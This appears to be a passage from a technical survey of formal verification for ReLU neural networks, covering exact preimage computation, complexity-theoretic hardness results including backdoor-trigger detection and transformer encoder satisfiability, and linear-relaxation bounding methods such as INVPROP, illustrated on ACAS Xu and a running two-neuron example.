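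Almost all of this effort goes into empty pieces. In the parking network, each hidden neuron switches on or off along one straight line through the two-dimensional input space. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 of the million patterns can occur. Forets and Schilling also noticed that most pieces were empty in experiments with wide layers.

The number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. With five inputs instead of two, the same 20 neurons could produce up to 21,700 regions. With 20 or more inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns can occur, so a cleverer program could no longer save work by skipping patterns that no input produces.

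The number of pieces grows with depth, because every piece that survives one ReLU layer splits again at the layer before it. With k layers of n neurons, there can be 2ᵏⁿ pieces. In a talk on their paper, Forets and Schilling noted that in practice the number grows much faster backward than forward, which they suspect is because backward sets quickly become unbounded. The second row of the table above shows how this faster growth could happen. Its piece requires z₁ ≥ 4, which no input in the square can produce, but the contradiction appears only when the computation reaches the inputs. In a deeper network, such a piece might split many times before anyone could discard it.

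One response is to make the network smaller. An earlier group had used five layers of 25 neurons for the collision avoidance task and reached 97% to 98% agreement with the lookup table. Matoba and Fleuret trained their network to pick the best advisory directly, instead of reproducing a score for each one, and matched that agreement with two layers of 25. They then used the symmetry between encounters on the left and right to exceed 97% with a single layer of 24. For their published picture of the preimages, they used a network with 16 neurons and about 96% agreement, and fixed the angle of approach so that only the two position inputs varied.

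This gave exact borders between the five advisories. The usual alternative is to divide the inputs into a grid and analyse each cell. With 200 divisions along each of the three inputs, the grid has eight million cells, and the network gives different advisories at different corners in about 1% of them. Anyone doing a worst-case analysis has to assume that an aircraft anywhere in such a cell might receive any of those advisories. A finer grid reduces the share of ambiguous cells but cannot remove them.

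### Cutting up the input domain instead

One can avoid empty patterns by starting with the input domain and dividing it only where a neuron switches. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) does this for two-dimensional domains. It starts with one polygon and goes through the network layer by layer, calculating each layer's weighted sums at the corners of every polygon. If a sum is positive at one corner and negative at another, the tool cuts the polygon along the line where that sum is zero. After the last layer, the network is linear on each resulting polygon.

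The calculation runs forward, but Kwiatkowska and Zhang classify it as a backward method because it ends with an exact description of the input space. The preimage consists of the parts of each polygon where the network's linear formula gives an output in the target set.

If the safe set is a single polyhedron, there is a shortcut. A linear function maps a polygon into such a set whenever it maps the corners there, so it is enough to check the corners. On the upper half of the running example, the cuts leave three triangles with five distinct corners:

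| Corner | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No value exceeds 4, so these five evaluations prove the property for every point in the upper half. Checking only the corners is not enough for requirements like φ₃ of ACAS Xu, where the unsafe set is a polyhedron and the safe set is everything outside it. A polygon's corners could then all be safe while its middle is unsafe, so one has to solve a small linear program for each polygon.

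Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the tool on an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and so allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns. On eight two-dimensional slices, the tool found between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons and took 10 to 13 seconds per slice. DeepPoly, a tool that computes forward bounds, took 39 to 47 seconds per slice after they had divided each one into 3,025 cells, and its map of the advisories was still imprecise. The comparison is not entirely fair to DeepPoly. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, explains that DeepPoly was designed for yes-or-no questions about small regions with many inputs.

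The exact map showed an asymmetrical border between "strong left" and "strong right" and pockets of strong turns inside regions of weak ones. The researchers then modified the network to remove such faults. If the network has a suitable design, correcting its outputs at the polygons' corners also corrects them everywhere inside the polygons.

However, each slice fixes three of the five inputs: both speeds and the intruder's heading. A proof for one slice does not apply to a slightly different speed, and no finite number of slices covers the five-dimensional domain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the one-dimensional version, which is exact along a line, and suggested using it to look for counterexamples before running a slower complete verifier. Slices seem best used the same way when more than two inputs vary.

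In two dimensions, an ordered list of corners fully describes a polygon, because each edge joins one corner to the next. In higher dimensions, a program also has to keep track of faces, the edges of those faces and so on. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found the overhead too large.

Polyhedral marching can handle more inputs because it works with inequalities instead of corners. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) uses this method to convert a ReLU network into an explicit list of polyhedra, each with its own linear formula. The search can start at any input, whose activation pattern determines the region around it. Some neuron switches on or off at each side of the region, so flipping that neuron gives the neighboring region's pattern. In the running example, a search from (0.5, 0) starts in the right wedge, where both neurons are on. Crossing the line x₁ = x₂ turns the second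 neuron off and leads to the top wedge, while crossing x₁ = −x₂ turns the first one off and leads to the bottom wedge. One more crossing from either the top or bottom wedge leads to the left wedge.

A search like this can stop at the first violation, but a proof of safety has to visit every region in the input domain. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports how quickly a similar search finds violations in ACAS Xu networks with all five inputs free. For each network that violates φ₃ or its companion φ₄, the search found a violation in the first region it examined. The networks that violate φ₃ must be among the three that Katz and colleagues left out. For most of the networks that violate φ₂, the search had to examine up to 10,000 regions.

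The later *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) applies the method to control systems and names the poor scaling of each backward step as its main drawback. The computation is considerably faster for homeomorphic networks, which are continuous and have a continuous inverse. For such a network, the preimage of a connected set is also connected, so a search can find all of it by spreading outward from one piece.

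### Asking only whether the unsafe preimage is empty

Often an engineer only needs to know whether any of the unsafe preimage lies in the input domain. A constraint solver can decide this without listing the preimage's pieces. Given the limits on the inputs, the network's equations and the negation of the property, it either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

Mixed-integer programming is one way to do this. It extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers, which can represent "on" and "off". Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the standard encoding of h = ReLU(z), with a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

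h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0. In the running example, both sums lie between −2 and 2. Solvers of this type generally don't accept strict inequalities such as y > 4, so in practice one maximizes y instead. The maximum is 6 on the full square, which again refutes the property there, and 4 on the upper half, which again proves it there.

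If the first few on-or-off choices already contradict the other constraints, the solver can discard every pattern that includes them without trying each one. Good bounds also remove some choices in advance. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's larger network has four hidden neurons, but the sum entering the third is never negative, so that neuron needs no δ. This leaves eight combinations instead of sixteen.

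Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, postpones deciding whether each neuron is on or off. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. At first it allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its sum, then it repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs have failed. Many neurons may never need splitting, although the number of cases is still exponential in the worst case.

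The largest problems for which researchers obtained exact answers differ in what they computed:

| Source | Task | Inputs that vary | ReLU neurons | What they computed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matoba and Fleuret | Collision avoidance | 2 | 16 | Preimages of all five advisories | Exact map for one angle of approach |
| Zhang and colleagues | Parking | 2 | 20 | Preimage of one label | 10 polyhedra in 52 minutes |
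| Zhang and colleagues | VCAS | 3 | 21 | Preimage of one advisory | 131 polyhedra in 106 minutes |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | ACAS Xu | 2 | 300 | All linear regions in a slice | About 31,000 to 39,000 polygons in 10 to 13 seconds |
| Katz and colleagues | ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | Whether the unsafe preimage is empty | φ₃ proved for 42 networks, φ₇ timed out |

Nobody in this group computed a complete preimage for an ACAS Xu network over all five inputs. The solver handled all five by returning only a yes-or-no answer and, if the answer was no, a single counterexample.

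All these methods are exact only if their arithmetic is exact. Reluplex and SyReNN both use floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed number of digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that their results may therefore be slightly off, and suggest using exact fractions or rechecking the final result at higher precision. Rounding matters most when a property holds with no margin. On the upper half of the running example, the output at (1, 0) equals the limit of 4, so an error in the last digit could turn a valid proof into a false alarm.

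## Complexity theory: which verification problems have efficient algorithms

All the exact methods in the previous section can take exponential time. Complexity theorists study whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, for instance with its square or cube. Three terms come up repeatedly:

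- NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP: an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class.
- A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so the short proofs exist for "no".
- A #P-hard problem asks for a number, and is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

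Deciding whether a ReLU network has an unsafe input is in NP. An activation pattern can serve as a short proof that one exists, because a linear program can confirm that some permitted input has this pattern and an unsafe output. Deciding whether the network is safe is the same problem with yes and no swapped, so it is in coNP. A proof of safety may have to cover exponentially many patterns, and nobody knows a general way to shorten it.

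Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems.

### A logic puzzle as a network

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of three-term clauses, such as "a or not b or c". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

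Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a ReLU network that simulates any such puzzle. It has one input z for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works in three steps:

1. For each variable, the network computes 2(z − ½) and 2(½ − z) and clips both to the range from 0 to 1, using two ReLUs each. The first value is 1 if the variable is true, and the second is 1 if it is false.
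2. For each clause, it adds the values of the three terms and clips the sum to the same range. The result is 1 if at least one term is true.
3. The output is the sum of the clause values.

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is therefore the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. If the puzzle has m clauses and any output above m − ½ is unsafe, then every solution of the puzzle is an unsafe input.

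The verifier also has to consider fractional inputs. Wurm proves that these can't reach the unsafe set unless the puzzle has a solution, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. At a = 0.8, b = 0.9 and c = 0.3, for example, the clause "a or not b or c" has the value 0.6, and rounding raises it to 1. The network is therefore safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons for n variables, so an efficient complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT efficiently. This makes safety verification for ReLU networks coNP-complete, a result Wurm credits to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange.

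### Few inputs

The puzzle network needs one input for every variable, but a controller may have only five inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether verification is easy when the number of inputs is small.

The starting point is an algorithm that, like polyhedral marching, lists every linear region and solves linear programs on each. In a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons in each of the ℓ − 1 hidden layers, the first hidden layer divides the input space into at most about n^d regions. Each later hidden layer can divide each existing region into about n^d smaller ones, so the total can reach about n^((ℓ−1)d). The running time is proportional to this total, apart from a polynomial factor.

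In the two-neuron example, n = 2, d = 2 and ℓ = 2, which gives the four wedges. If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, this algorithm is formally efficient. With two inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of regions. But with five inputs and six hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

An algorithm would be much better if d affected only a separate factor of its running time, as in 2^d × n³. Froese and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions, even for a single hidden layer. They also show that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which is a sharper bound. This hypothesis is the assumption that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP.

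The proof encodes a different problem as a network. Given k teams of n people, the problem is to choose one person from each team so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Trying every combination takes about n^k steps, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Each person is assigned a number, and the network has one input per team. The network adds a narrow spike of height 1 to its output wherever an input matches the number of someone on its team, and another wherever the sum of two inputs matches the sum for two people who know each other. The numbers come from a sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum identifies the pair. Five teams give five inputs and ten pairs, so the output reaches 15 only if a suitable group exists. An algorithm that checked networks much faster than enumeration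 for every number of inputs would therefore also find such groups faster than the hypothesis allows.

Each neuron in this construction has only a few non-zero weights, none very large, so restricting verification to networks with sparse, small weights would not help. The result leaves open whether an algorithm could run in time n^(cd) for some constant c below 1. Halving the exponent, for example, would reduce 10²⁰ steps to 10¹⁰.

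If depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Successive layers can extract the digits of that input, which can encode a whole assignment of values to variables.

### Narrow networks

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also limits the width, but keeps a single input between 0 and 1 and allows any depth. At width 1, verification is efficient because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and it has few linear pieces. At width 4, deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

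An assignment can be encoded as a single number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers. A ReLU network needs these gaps to read a digit because its output is continuous and can't jump between values.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 encode no assignment, so the network also has to recognise invalid inputs. The idealised test function returns 4x − 1 if the first digit of x is 1, 4x − 3 if it is 3, and 1 otherwise. Each application removes one valid digit. Starting from 29/64, it gives 13/16, then 1/4, then 0. An input with an invalid digit goes to 1 and stays there. After n rounds, only the 2ⁿ valid encodings are at 0. The real network has to replace the jumps in this function with steep slopes. This lets through some inputs very close to shorter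 encodings, which an additional filter handles.

The slopes have to be extremely steep. For a puzzle with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the proof's formula makes each sloping section about 2⁻⁴⁹²⁴ wide, far below the smallest positive number that standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. Assuming P ≠ NP, the proof rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every narrow network in exact arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about any narrow network that someone might train.

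### Other properties of the same network

Wurm classifies properties by how often their definitions switch between "for all" and "there exists". Safety has no switch: for all permitted inputs, the output is safe. The same is true of several properties that compare two inputs:

- Monotonicity requires that raising one input never lowers the output, as in the earlier example of the loan applicants.
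- Non-interference requires that the output never depends on inputs marked as secret.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a protected attribute never changes the decision.

All three properties are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, like ordinary safety, and a safety verifier can check them once the property is written in a suitable form. Wurm warns that exact non-interference is too strict to be useful. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the trained network will usually depend on it slightly and fail the test. A tolerant version requires two groups of inputs to produce nearly the same range of outputs, so for every input in one group there must exist an input in the other with a similar output. No current verifier handles a property of this form directly.

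A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that forces a particular label on any image containing it. Detecting one also involves a switch from "there exists" to "for all", because the question is whether there exists a trigger that makes the network give that label for all images. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP and coNP, when the trigger's values come from a finite list. So no complete detector can work by making a polynomial number of robustness queries, unless the levels of the polynomial hierarchy turn out to be the same, which most theorists doubt.

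The proof does not extend to triggers with arbitrary real values. In the puzzle network, a trigger value of ½ makes both a variable and its negation false, which no truth assignment can do. It is not known whether the problem is equally hard for such triggers. Wurm suggests that similar in-between values could explain why detectors that search over continuous triggers sometimes report backdoors that nobody planted, but does not test this experimentally.

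The problem also changes when the weights are uncertain. Suppose the 3 in the two-neuron example could be any number w from 2.9 to 3.1, because of memory faults or imprecise analogue hardware. The output then contains w × ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a product of two unknowns. In a deep network, later layers multiply such products by more uncertain weights, so the linear inequalities of ordinary verification become polynomial ones. Wurm shows that finding a dangerous combination of weights and inputs is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That decision problem defines the class ∃ℝ, which theorists believe is strictly larger than NP.

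Verification with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-hard even when the permitted ranges are very narrow and the network has no activation function, which would otherwise make it easy to verify. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no polynomial-size mixed-integer encoding can handle uncertain weights. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional layers. The case where every weight appears only once is open.

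Counting violations is also harder than finding one. If the inputs of the puzzle network can only be 0 or 1, its unsafe inputs are exactly the solutions of the puzzle, so counting them is #P-hard. Listing them is at least as hard, since a full list can be counted. Bournez and colleagues show that counting the inputs with output zero is #P-complete even at width 3, if inputs are restricted to valid encodings. The difficulty of counting matters for quantitative properties such as "at least 90% of the domain is safe". For real-valued inputs, where the safe share is measured by volume, Wurm expects similar hardness but leaves the question open.

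### Approximate bounds and noisy weights

Sound but incomplete methods avoid these results by returning bounds that may be loose. However, a construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) rules out an efficient method whose bounds are always nearly tight. It turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

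Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which all clauses can be true together from puzzles in which at most 90% can. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can give an upper bound on every network's maximum that is never more than 10% too high. Froese and colleagues rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor, though this is partly because the maximum of their networks is either positive or at most zero, and any such approximation would distinguish these cases.

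Soltanalian's main question is whether networks that are hard to verify are rare because their weights have to be exactly right, as in the narrow construction. There is a precedent in linear programming, where the simplex algorithm can take exponential time on contrived problems, but adding a little random noise to any problem makes it fast on average.

Verification remains hard when small random noise is added to a network. Soltanalian adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and offset, when the original values lie between −1 and 1. No sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of all networks, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The proof uses Håstad's gap. For a puzzle with m clauses, the network's maximum is at least m/60 above or below the safety threshold. The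 combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but it is almost always smaller than this margin. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is under 0.04% for the puzzles in the proof, which all have at least 64 clauses.

So we can't dismiss all hard networks as numerical curiosities. But the original networks encode logic puzzles, and the number of inputs grows with the size of the puzzle. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

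### Transformer encoders

Transformers are the networks behind modern language models. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and produces one result, such as whether a message is spam. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. This covers many safety questions, such as whether a filter could accept a message that contains a forbidden pattern.

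In an idealised model, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The proof encodes a tiling puzzle and assumes texts of unlimited length, exact arithmetic and attention only to the highest-scoring positions. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits used in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

A limit on length makes the problem decidable, since an algorithm can try every text up to the limit. Trying them all is rarely practical, because with 50,000 possible symbols there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of length ten. In the idealised model, the bounded problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in the limit. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

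The problem is also decidable, even with no limit on length, under fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits. Positions in a long text must eventually share the same numerical codes, but Sälzer and colleagues prove that this version is still NEXPTIME-hard. Real systems use fixed-width arithmetic and limited text lengths, so the undecidability result does not apply to them directly. None of these results rules out incomplete methods.

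Finite precision doesn't make feed-forward networks easy to verify either. Wurm cites 2026 work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showing that verification in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for properties stated in terms of individual bits. Theorists believe that PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, is larger than NP.

### Input-convex networks

A network is input-convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes its output a convex function of the input. The two-neuron example is input-convex because its output weights are 1 and 3. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the corresponding change in the input, so it limits how far a small disturbance can move the output. Froese and colleagues show that some Lipschitz constants are easier to compute for input-convex networks.

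The constant depends on how we measure the change in the input. The example's slopes in its four wedges are (4, −2), (1, 1), (3, −3) and (0, 0). If we add up the sizes of the changes in both inputs, the constant is the largest single absolute slope, 4. If we count only the largest change in any one input, as in local robustness, the constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes in any wedge, 6. Changing each input by up to 0.1 can therefore change the output by at most 0.6.

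For any input-convex network, an algorithm can find the first constant in polynomial time. Finding the second takes 2^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs, because the algorithm solves one linear program for each combination of signs. Five inputs require 32 programs, but an image with hundreds of pixels requires far too many to solve. For ordinary Euclidean distance, Froese and colleagues cite three independent papers from 2026 showing that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can run in a fixed polynomial times a factor that depends only on d, even for convex networks.

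Convexity also helps with some safety properties, because a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. Checking an upper limit therefore takes 2^d evaluations, one per corner, regardless of the network's depth or width. In the example, the corners of the square give 0, 0, 2 and 6, so the maximum is 6. The method does not extend to properties like φ₃ of ACAS Xu, which compare two scores, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. An input-convex network also can't represent a task whose correct output is not a convex function of the input.

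### Which results are conditional

The last column of this table gives the assumption under which each lower bound holds.

| Problem | Status | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, no activation functions | Polynomial | None |
| Safety, width 1, one input | Polynomial | None |
| Safety, fixed depth and number of inputs | Polynomial, with an exponent of about (ℓ−1)d | Exponential Time Hypothesis, for the claim that the exponent must grow with d |
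| Unsafe input exists, width 4, one input, any depth | NP-complete; widths 2 and 3 open | P ≠ NP |
| Safety, monotonicity, non-interference, any ReLU network | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Counting unsafe inputs that consist of zeros and ones | #P-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Backdoor trigger with values from a finite list | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP; a stronger assumption for "harder than safety" |
| Safety with uncertain, shared weights | As hard as polynomial systems | P ≠ NP; ∃ℝ ≠ NP for "harder than safety" |
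| Safety after random noise on the weights | No complete verifier is efficient on average for every network | NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithms |
| Transformer encoder accepts some text, idealised | Undecidable | None |
| Transformer encoder accepts some text, fixed-width arithmetic | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | None |
| Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network | Polynomial, or 2^d times a polynomial, depending on the distance | None |

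The two lower bounds for transformers don't rely on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. One shows undecidability, and the other shows NEXPTIME-hardness, which is known to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. Most of the other lower bounds would fail if P = NP.

### The worst case and the networks people use

ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the enumeration bound is 50^(6×5) = 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ regions. A computer that handled a million regions per second would need about 3 × 10³⁷ years. Yet Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for 42 of these networks. (A later section gives solving times for current tools.)

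A worst-case hardness result describes how running time grows over an infinite family of networks. It shows that some of them are hard for any algorithm, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. The upper bound on the number of regions can also be far higher than the actual number. On a two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu, the bound is 50¹², or about 2 × 10²⁰, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer than 40,000 regions on each slice they examined.

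The size of the input domain probably explains part of the gap. A neuron that never switches inside the domain creates no new regions there. The box for φ₃ is tiny compared with the domain of φ₇, on which the same solver ran out of time, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two properties also differ in other ways. Solvers can also discard many patterns at once, and a property that holds by a wide margin may need only rough bounds.

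No one has yet used these observations to prove a theorem that predicts which trained networks are easy to verify. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. Engineers who need a predictable running time can choose a restricted design, such as an input-convex network, or train the network so that simple bounds are enough to verify it.

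## Proofs from bounds: enclosing the preimage when it cannot be computed exactly

An exact preimage may need a separate polyhedron for every activation pattern. Linear relaxation avoids most of that work by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Combining these bounds across the network gives two linear functions of the input, one that the output never exceeds and one that it never falls below. These functions are quick to compute and are enough to build outer and inner approximations of the preimage.

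### Lines above and below a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases ReLU is already linear over the range. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided. Its graph then bends at zero, and it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

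It also never falls below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both sums range from −2 to 2 over the square, so the upper line for each neuron is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + 3((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4.

The right-hand side is at most 7 on the square, which proves the requirement y ≤ 7. Interval arithmetic could not prove this because its bound is 8. For the original limit of 4, the formula implies that every unsafe input satisfies 2x₁ > x₂. This outer approximation covers half the square, although only 6.9% of the square is unsafe.

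The lower lines produce an inner approximation. With α = 1 for both neurons, y is at least 4x₁ − 2x₂, so every input with 2x₁ − x₂ > 2 is unsafe. These inputs form a triangle that covers 90% of the true unsafe preimage. With α = 0 for the first neuron, the result is the smaller triangle from the first section, x₁ − x₂ > 4/3, which covers 80%. Every choice of α gives a valid proof, so a program can search for the one with the best approximation.

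### Splitting the domain or the neurons

The upper line is loosest when l and u are far apart, so it helps to divide the problem into parts with narrower ranges. Suppose we cut the square at x₁ = 0. In the left half, both sums lie between −2 and 1, and the new upper lines give a bound of 10/3 on the output, which certifies the entire half. In the right half, the sums lie between −1 and 2, and every unsafe input satisfies 2x₁ − x₂ > 1, so the outer approximation is now a triangle covering a quarter of the square.

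One can also split on the second neuron. Where it is off, the output is at most 2, so that part is safe. Where it is on, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ − x₂, so only the first neuron still needs a linear bound. Every unsafe input then satisfies 7x₁ − 5x₂ > 6, a region that covers 12.9% of the square. Splitting on the first neuron as well makes the result exact.

Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. The verifier discards each part that the bounds settle and splits the rest again. For ReLU networks, the method is complete if it keeps splitting neurons until none is undecided, but in the worst case that means going through all 2ⁿ patterns. Much of the research is therefore about tightening the bounds before a split and choosing better splits.

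### Interpolation, one layer at a time

Dathathri and colleagues use relaxation only to limit the range of values they have to consider at each layer. Their approximations come from symbolic interpolation, a technique from software verification. To find an outer approximation of the inputs that lead to a target set, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on sample inputs whose outputs are outside the target set, and record the values that enter each layer.
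2. At the last layer, search for a simple union of polyhedra that contains every value leading to the target set and none of the recorded values. Such a set is an interpolant, and a theorem of logic guarantees that one exists.
3. Check with a verifier that the candidate leaves out no value that leads to the target set. If it does, add that value to the requirements and search again.
4. Use the finished set as the target for the layer before, and continue back to the inputs.

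The recorded values keep the approximation from growing too large, and the verifier ensures that it is sound. For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, the outer approximation for one quadrant's label had five polyhedra and the inner approximation had two.

Their cart-pole network has four inputs: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Each outer approximation took under five minutes to compute and was the union of just two half-spaces. As a test, they removed the network and controlled the cart with the approximation for "left", which still earned a perfect score. So the approximation must be close to the network in the states the cart normally visits, though the test provides little evidence about other states.

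A larger example is a swimming robot with eight inputs. The researchers approximated the states in which the network commands a large torque, then built a monitor that receives slightly inaccurate measurements of the state. The monitor used the approximation to check whether the true state could be one of the high-torque ones, which took 0.14 seconds on average, without analysing the network again.

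Because the verifier checks one layer at a time, its running time grows almost linearly with depth. But it grows exponentially with layer width, so the method suits narrow networks.

### Using the output constraint inside the network

INVPROP, the algorithm of Kotha and colleagues, narrows the range of each neuron by considering only inputs that lead to an unsafe output.

The running example shows how. According to the first relaxation, x₂ − 2x₁ is never positive for an unsafe input. Adding half of it to x₁ therefore can't increase x₁, so for every unsafe input

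x₁ ≥ x₁ + ½(x₂ − 2x₁) = ½x₂ ≥ −½.

In optimization theory, the multiplier ½ is called a dual variable. Any nonnegative multiplier gives a correct bound. For instance, zero gives x₁ ≥ −1, the edge of the square. INVPROP improves its multipliers by gradient ascent on a graphics processor and can stop at any time with a valid bound. The alternative, solving a separate linear program for every neuron, is too slow for most networks.

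The same calculation shows that for unsafe inputs, the first neuron's sum is at least −3/2 and the second's is at least −1/2, up from −2 for both. New upper lines based on these ranges shrink the outer approximation from 50% to 18.8% of the square. In this smaller region x₁ − x₂ is at least 7/16, so the second neuron is on for every unsafe input and no longer needs a relaxation. Another round shrinks the approximation to 9.8% of the square, still without splitting.

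More rounds shrink the polyhedron toward 8.3% but never below, because 8.3% is the size of the smallest convex set (one without dents) that contains all the unsafe inputs. The true preimage has a dent, so a single polyhedron that encloses it has to include some safe inputs.

INVPROP has to go over the network repeatedly because tightening one layer's bounds can improve the bounds of earlier layers as well as later ones. On a control benchmark, repeated rounds tightened the bounds inside the network by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the outer approximation by four orders of magnitude.

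### What "2,500 times tighter" refers to

Kotha and colleagues report outer approximations more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work. They measured this on a system with two variables, position and velocity, and a small controller. Each step of the system is a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, and the task was to enclose the states that reach an obstacle ten steps later. The earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and returned a set 4,021 times as large as the true one. Their method, INVPROP, took 18 seconds and returned a set 1.46 times as large as the true one.

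The true volumes are estimated from a million samples. The ratio also depends heavily on the number of steps, because ReBreach-LP's errors grow with each step backward. INVPROP's own accuracy of 1.46 is a better guide than the ratio to what a user can expect on a problem of this size.

Another test used a single step of a quadrotor model with six variables. ReBreach-LP divided the problem into 15,625 parts and enclosed the dangerous positions in a volume of 0.064 in 662 seconds. INVPROP needed no division and enclosed them in a volume of 0.0000249 in 214 seconds. The INVPROP paper describes this as 257 times tighter, although the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570.

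Another experiment shows how much accuracy can be lost by using a single convex set. A classifier with two inputs had learned to flag unfamiliar data, and the task was to enclose the inputs it treats as familiar. A mixed-integer solver, which uses no relaxation, took 1,562 seconds and returned a set 1.47 times the true size. INVPROP took 4 seconds and returned a set 4.39 times the true size. When the researchers divided the input domain into four, INVPROP took 12 seconds and the ratio fell to 1.14, so its four loose polyhedra together were more accurate than the solver's nearly optimal single polyhedron.

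The output constraint also helps with ordinary yes-or-no verification, where the tool only has to consider inputs that would violate the property. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a widely used forward verifier, and tested it on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. They set aside the easy cases, which left 116. The original tool proved 48 of these within five minutes each, and the extended tool proved six more.

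INVPROP has two main limits. With many inputs, it is practical only for enclosing the preimage in a box, since more complicated shapes require bounds in too many directions. If it tightens the bounds on every layer, the running time grows with the square of the network's depth.

### Building the preimage from many pieces

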